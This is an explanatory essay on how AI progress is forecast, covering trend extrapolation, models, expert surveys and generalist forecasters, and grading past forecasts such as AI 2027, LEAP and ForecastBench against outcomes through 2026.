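| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point of general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

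The authors got the last date by running the existing model many times and discarding every run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs mostly start with better research taste than the authors had assumed, and they include the further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the runs that fit both figures tend to grow more slowly.

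Filtering is a sensible way to use surprising evidence, but it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. The model's structure may be wrong, and the authors say their analysis of what went wrong is highly preliminary. Outsiders also can't check the main input, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. The agreement among the dates in the table is also less independent than it appears, since several use figures from the same company.

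The first and last stages of the model need separate evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's report strongly supports an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately supports an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people. He reasons that a doubling of speed rules out the view that computing power was already a tight limit, but that companies could still run short of it for experiments later.

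### Surveying experts

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. Some gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

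The wording of the questions made a large difference. In 2023, the answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Asking how likely something is by a given year also tends to produce later dates than asking for the year directly.

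Wording affects estimates of harm too. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different random group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents probably had no settled probability in mind and reacted to whatever the question brought to mind.

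Even a well-worded question can leave out conditions that affect the answer. "When will AI be able to do this?" has an earlier answer than "When will companies use AI for this?", because companies take time to adopt new tools. Respondents also need to know whether to allow for wars, regulation or a deliberate slowdown, and whether to give their own view or adjust it towards what other experts think.

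Survey results also depend on who responds. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. Conference authors know how AI systems work, but few of them have practice at forecasting, and many haven't seen what the leading companies are developing. Employees of those companies have, but they may be too enthusiastic about their own products. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which at least makes it possible to distinguish changes of mind from changes in who replied.

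### Asking skilled generalists

There is no base rate for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, so superforecasters and other tournament forecasters look for several imperfect comparisons, adjust each for how AI differs, and combine the results.

One crude comparison treats every year of AI research so far as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have never happened, gives the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts after n failures as

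1 − (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

AI research got its name in 1956, so counting each year as a failed attempt gives about 70 failures by 2026. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. But a forecaster could just as reasonably count research effort instead of years. If the next decade brings as much effort as all the years before it, the same formula gives about 50%. The estimates differ because the forecasters disagree about what counts as an attempt, which they can't settle by looking up a record.

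Forecasters also split a large event into steps. Suppose AI has to complete five steps before it can take over a company's research. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 33%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%, so small errors in the estimate for each step can produce a large error in the overall forecast. The forecaster must also estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. A breakthrough that gets AI through the first step may well help with the second, and a forecaster who ignores this will give too low an answer.

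Superforecasters usually share information and arguments, which works well when one of them has found a fact that the others missed, but less well when they disagree about which comparison to use. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments for months, but their views on the risk from AI hardly converged.

Generalists can forecast more reliably when the large question is narrowed to a smaller one that resolves soon. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders forecast the best-fitting doubling time as of 31 December 2026. They gave a 53% chance that it would be under four months and a 5% chance that it would be over seven. The rules allow for a new set of tasks if it is clearly a successor and comparably difficult, so traders have to predict METR's methods as well as AI progress.

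### Dates, capabilities and consequences

The four methods answer different questions, and one can contradict another only when both are about the same event under the same conditions.

| Method | Dates | Capabilities | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends | When a measure will reach a given level if growth continues | Only the skills that the measure covers | None without further assumptions |
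| Building models | When AI will pass a milestone that nobody has yet observed, if the assumptions hold | Broad milestones, such as replacing all researchers | How AI might speed up its own development, but rarely how society would respond |
| Surveying experts | What a group believes, for any event | Anything a question can describe | Opinions on jobs or extinction, often outside the respondents' expertise |
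| Asking generalists | The chance of an event by a given date, allowing for delays and politics | Best when the question has a clear test | Laws, adoption and public reaction, with few close precedents |

Suppose someone wants to know how many programmers will have jobs in 2030. METR's trend may show how long a coding task AI will be able to complete by then, but not whether companies will trust the AI with their software or whether cheaper software will lead customers to order more. An economist may know more about demand, and a generalist may be better at guessing how quickly companies will change, but all three forecasts could still be wrong about the technology.

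Combining methods can help when one forecast leaves something out. Lifland and colleagues, for example, leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. As an illustration, suppose a model gives a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and generalist forecasters give a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The 70% and 49% forecasts are compatible, because the first assumes no slowdown.

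## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most people who forecast AI progress in recent years underestimated its pace. Their largest errors were about mathematics and AI companies' revenue. They were more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected little change by now. Some critics accept that AI has done better on tests than forecast, but argue that it performs far worse in real work than the boldest forecasts imply.

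### Two early tournaments

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. The resulting AI Progress Tournament had cash prizes and 111 questions, with horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved clearly. The crowd's combined forecasts underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall lean towards fast or slow progress. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

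Some of the questions had little to do with AI, including several about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd also did worse than usual, averaging a score of 0.70 in the tournament compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus' numerical questions. Spreading probability evenly over the permitted range earned a score of zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is rare on Metaculus.

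The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

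| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists did better than superforecasters on all four questions, but still didn't do well. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95.

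Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were almost equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters were closer on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters generally expected slow change, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI.

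Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term dangers. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose views to trust.

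### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people in AI, and they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were fairly accurate.

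| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

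The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that OpenAI announced o3, with a FrontierMath score of 24%, while the survey was open. That score was already above the median of the end-of-2025 forecasts submitted before the announcement. Later respondents gave higher forecasts, which raised the overall median to 40%.

Respondents were furthest off on Cybench. Some thought the benchmark was hard and did not look at the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since skill at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified because companies were competing hard on it and scores on such tests often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range.

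Revenue was a bigger surprise. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch calculates that even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

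Respondents instead overestimated how much public opinion would change. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to rise from less than 0.5% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The biological question was hard to resolve because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. AI Digest at first expected to leave it unresolved, but Epoch later counted it as a Yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition.

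People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a longer record with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. They have answered regular surveys since June 2025, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panellists estimate the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the outcome. This lets the institute separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people, and each accounts for about half of the total spread.

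In the first surveys, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US working hours, use 7% of US electricity and score 75% on FrontierMath. The public's median forecast for FrontierMath was 50%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and were slightly more cautious where they differed. Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, some of whom were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029.

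The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and the rest something slower, would have answered 23% even though she saw no chance of the panel settling on "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in its report and in the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

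Most LEAP questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040 and have not resolved. Early evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts of AI capabilities were too low. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so AI as a whole had improved less than the scores suggested. This is a fair point about the pace of progress, but the experts were forecasting the best single score, which reached the level they expected for 2030 four or five years early.

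In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year, meaning the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% success. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

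The experts' median is about what one gets by assuming that the horizon doubles every seven months, the old long-run rate:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

where 8.4 is the number of months from the start of the survey to the end of the year. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours.

The panel's forecasts of AI's importance have risen slightly since 2025. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This means AI that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. If the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for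 when is 2050.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared these and other forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd belongs to the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
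| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

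Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, but AI still passed it a year early. The LiveCodeBench Pro figure is well above the institute's 33%, perhaps because the benchmark's set of problems keeps changing.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, reports worse results for famous predictions. Of five that had come due by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal was right. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would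 join the workforce that year. But the site selects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be bolder than what AI company leaders usually expect.

Todd's comparison is biased in the opposite direction, because several of the forecasts are for the end of 2026. An underestimate is obvious as soon as AI beats the forecast, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until the deadline. A comparison made in October will therefore contain too many underestimates. For example, Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of December may turn out to be too high. The bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, because the score of 94% in September was already far above the forecast of 32%.

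Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Murphy and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found small effects on employment overall, although one suggested that AI was reducing hiring of beginners in the occupations most exposed to it. These forecasts deserve only moderate credit. Technologies rarely have large national effects within 18 months, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same prediction.

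#### A famous open problem

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

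LEAP panellists had considered the same possibility a year before it happened. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median was December 2035, but only 17 people had made forecasts.

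In their written explanations, the panel's optimists cited recent success at the Olympiad and on FrontierMath. They also cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem within a year or a year and a half. He turned out to mean Navier–Stokes, which a rival company solved about two months after that period ended.

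Pessimists replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. They thought solving one would require new concepts, and that language models could not produce them. They also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

Some of the forecasts were low partly because of procedural requirements. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so many pessimists treated 2027 and 2030 as almost impossible. The Metaculus question requires that the AI work independently and that the result be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A forecaster could have expected AI to do the mathematics by 2026 and still given a later date on either question. But Todd didn't mention any such rule when he explained his own 7% forecast. He had expected a wider gap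 between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

Few people predicted the result. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The psychologist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions that can be compared with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, so that one moving half as fast as predicted would count as 50%. In February 2026, they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in.

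The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately, which they considered a worse guide, would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, even in February.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The estimated speedup of AI research from AI was also lower than predicted, mainly because the authors decided that their starting estimate had been too high.

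Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was at 66% of the pace predicted in the originally published graph. But that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace that a correctly drawn graph of the model's prediction would have shown.

In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people, by the end of the year. If progress from April 2025 onward ran at a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At a constant 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

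Many readers thought the scenario was far too fast, so being 25% behind schedule is a good result. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. It was also too slow in places. For example, it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

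### Is progress slower in real work?

Naam agrees that AI has improved quickly on benchmarks, and says that the people who forecast this were often "stunningly accurate". He objects to treating benchmark progress as progress in real work. He compares METR's measure with the time horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google. For the latest models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to estimate what METR would have found.

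By this method, the best AI on 1 September 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which are therefore about 12 minutes and nine minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gaps fall to the 33-fold and 41-fold described earlier. *AI 2027* implied horizons more than 110 times those inside the two companies. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the METR trend would suggest.

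This is compatible with the 104% grade for time horizons in *AI 2027*, because Lifland and Kokotajlo were comparing their prediction with METR's tasks, while Naam is comparing it with messier work. The prediction can be right about the tasks it described and still mislead anyone who uses it to estimate when AI research will be automated.

In an addendum, Naam lists and answers three objections from critics. The capabilities index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and Naam has little data on it because, he complains, it has released much less than they have. Finally, some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would greatly understate its real ability.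 Impossible tasks would explain less of the slow growth from June to October, unless their share was rising.

AI revenue, however, has grown faster than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected. Companies pay for AI because they find it useful, so this growth contradicts the view that AI has improved only on tests. The growth is still consistent with Naam's figures, because an AI that reliably completes only short tasks can be worth a lot to a programmer who checks its work.

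The disagreement is hard to settle because the public evidence is thin. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from published data but instead audited the data, covering 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon, too few to say much about how one depends on the other. Companies have become more secretive, and none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a published estimate of training compute. METR had not measured the time horizons of any of the 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

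Most of the measurements also came from one place. Of 71 results in the audit, 52 were from METR's time horizon programme. Costa summarises this with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of each source's share s:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

METR's share was 73.2%, which contributes 0.536 of the total H of 0.542. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally large sources that would be just as concentrated, here about 1.85. Only four of the 71 results were field experiments, which test AI in people's real work.

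Costa stresses that the sample is not a complete list of AI systems and that forecasting AI remains possible. METR's 52 results are valuable, but they share tasks and methods, so a flaw in these could affect them all. The forecasting record calls for the same caution because it repeatedly uses the same two measures. FrontierMath appears in the AI Digest survey, LEAP and Todd's scoring, while METR's time horizon appears in LEAP, Todd's scoring, the grading of *AI 2027* and Naam's criticism. Several groups' underestimates of these two measures are weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI progress than the same number of underestimates on unrelated measures would be.

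### When would AI match the best forecasters?

Forecasting is one of the few AI capabilities with both dated public predictions and a later test to check them against. On a podcast in 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) compared the two guesses with results from ForecastBench. The best language model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 equaled about 15 months of improvement. If the scores kept improving linearly, the best models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

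Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, repeated the calculation with newer systems. The gap had shrunk to 0.017, and the projected date for closing it was still November 2026. They expected AI to catch up on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August.

AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity overall, about four months before the projected date and well within the interval. Cowen's guess was close but slightly late, and Silver's was far too late. Linear extrapolation did well, but over less than a year and on a measure that the forecasters had designed themselves.

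LEAP panellists had expected slower progress than the trend implied. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, they forecast when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters, who had badly underestimated AI at mathematics, gave the earliest median date, 2028. The medians for experts and the public were 2030 and 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish". Many who expected AI to win early also said the win would mean little, partly because the human score was old. One forecaster pointed out that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them would eventually beat that score by luck. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

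The LEAP question is still open, because neither the July result nor the summer Metaculus contest, which Wilson reports was a near-tie, was a clear win for AI. If an AI forecaster takes a clear lead on ForecastBench before the end of 2027, even the superforecasters' median forecast will have been too late.

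## Why do methods that work elsewhere do worse on AI?

Good forecasters answer most questions by looking up how often similar things have happened, assuming change will be slow, reading the news and averaging several estimates. Forecasters who use these methods have mostly underestimated AI progress. Questions about AI differ from ordinary forecasting questions in six ways, and most of them also make it harder to learn from mistakes.

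| | Ordinary questions, on which researchers test AI forecasters | Questions about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of questions** | Hundreds in each round, on many subjects | Dozens, often about the same few benchmarks |
| **Time to resolution** | Mostly weeks or months | About a year for benchmark scores, decades for human-level AI |
| **Dependence between outcomes** | Low: protests in Niger have nothing to do with World Cup goals | High: one new model can raise many scores at once |
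| **Usefulness of base rates** | High for most questions | Low for events that have never happened |
| **Who holds the evidence** | Mostly public sources | A few companies hold much of the best evidence |
| **Can the forecast change the outcome?** | Rarely | Yes, by attracting money or prompting precautions |

### Too few independent questions

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two forecasters is better at predicting AI progress. Both answer the same questions, and she takes the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If the true average difference is δ and the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the number of independent questions she needs is

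n = 7.84 × σ²/δ²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of passing it if the difference is real. If δ is 0.02, about the gap between the best language model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025, and σ is 0.2, she needs 7.84 × 0.04/0.0004 = 784 questions.

Comparisons between people and AI forecasters are usually smaller than that, even on ordinary subjects. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 200 questions in ForecastBench's comparison with people and about 100 in Metaculus' contests between bots and experts. Alur and colleagues found only 48 questions in one Metaculus series that allowed a comparison with people. The researcher could reliably detect a difference of 0.04 with 200 questions, but the difference would have to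 be 0.08 with 48.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, she needs more questions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 3.7, from 784 to about 2,900. That is 42 times the 69 questions that had resolved in Metaculus' AI Progress Tournament when Open Philanthropy analysed it.

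The outcomes of forecasting questions about AI are correlated because the same few models are tested on all the benchmarks. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the best on SWE-Bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey test different skills, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that their scores tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. The companies that build the models also buy similar chips and copy one another's techniques. In a year of fast progress, a forecaster who expected it will therefore beat a cautious one on most of the questions, even if the cautious one reasons better.

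Writing more questions about the same models adds little information, so researchers mainly need more years of AI progress to study. By the same formula, 100 questions in a single group with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent questions, and a million would provide less than four. This makes the specialists' win over superforecasters on four AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament weak evidence that specialists are better at forecasting AI.

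### Few precedents and private evidence

In that tournament, teams had to predict how much more efficient it would become to train a system to classify images. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. Hadshar, who analysed the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes one team's view that growth like this usually reverts to the mean. Another team continued the trend, which meant a further 222-fold improvement by 2030. A third wrote that "base rate thinking does not help much with this question" and that stagnation might be just as plausible as exponential growth. Forecasters can calculate a base rate for elections or company failures from many similar cases, but these teams had one technology with a short history and had to decide whether it would behave like others.

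When questions take a long time to resolve, it is hard to find out who was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that nobody has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived. Someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores could be badly calibrated on that question.

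The most informative evidence is also often private. To judge how much AI is speeding up AI research, Sarma and colleagues would want companies' productivity figures and records of code changes. Outsiders can't normally see these, so even those who reason well can be months behind. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates sharply in November because METR had been allowed to look inside Anthropic.

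Forecasters need to be careful with the information AI companies do release. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Even people who use AI every day can misjudge its effect. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

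### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast about the World Cup, which has no effect on who scores, a forecast of rapid AI progress can attract investors and researchers who then speed up that progress. Sarma and colleagues compare this effect to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry used it to plan jointly, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace.

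A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI-assisted disaster if nobody expects one, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by half a point. If the forecast is f, the chance is

p = 0.3 − 0.5f

A forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts, because people respond to it. In an invented example, a forecast of 0% leaves the chance at 30%, a forecast of 30% lowers it to 15%, and only a forecast of 20% matches the chance it produces. To give that forecast, the forecaster has to predict how people will respond to her as well as what the technology will do.

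A forecaster could estimate the chance of a disaster if nobody takes precautions. But, as Sempere (2023) notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, that question can't resolve once somebody takes them. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have the same weakness because they assume no deliberate slowdown. If governments slow AI down, perhaps partly because of those dates, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

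Nobody has measured how much forecasts have changed AI's course. Enthusiastic forecasts probably attracted some of the investment that sped up progress and made cautious forecasts too low, but other explanations for the underestimates are easier to test.

### Why have so many forecasts been too low?

#### Expecting a return to the old trend

When Todd made his early forecasts in 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. The LEAP panel's forecast of METR's time horizon matched the old doubling time of seven months.

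The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected an even sharper slowdown. Hadshar calculates that their forecasts of spending on the largest AI training run implied growth of 6 to 11% a year up to 2050. Epoch, continuing recent trends, assumed growth of 34 to 91%. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million.

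The superforecasters had sensible reasons to expect a slowdown. One team pointed out that an earlier, even steeper trend in spending would have reached $200 billion by about 2023, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. By the team's estimate, GPT-3 cost only $4.6 million to train, so that trend had already broken. Exponential growth always ends, but the superforecasters expected it to end too soon. Of the four explanations, this one fits the widest range of errors.

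#### Distrust of strange outcomes

Hadshar's analysis allows a rough test of whether forecasters also reject conclusions because they sound like science fiction. Epoch's model estimated when transformative AI would arrive. The tournament defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. With the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and algorithms as inputs, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. For the specialists, the model gave 65%, and their direct answer was 16%.

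The forecasters' low expectations about spending and algorithms therefore explain only part of their scepticism. The rest may come from distrust of a strange result or from good reasons to reject Epoch's model, and it will be a long time before anyone can tell which.

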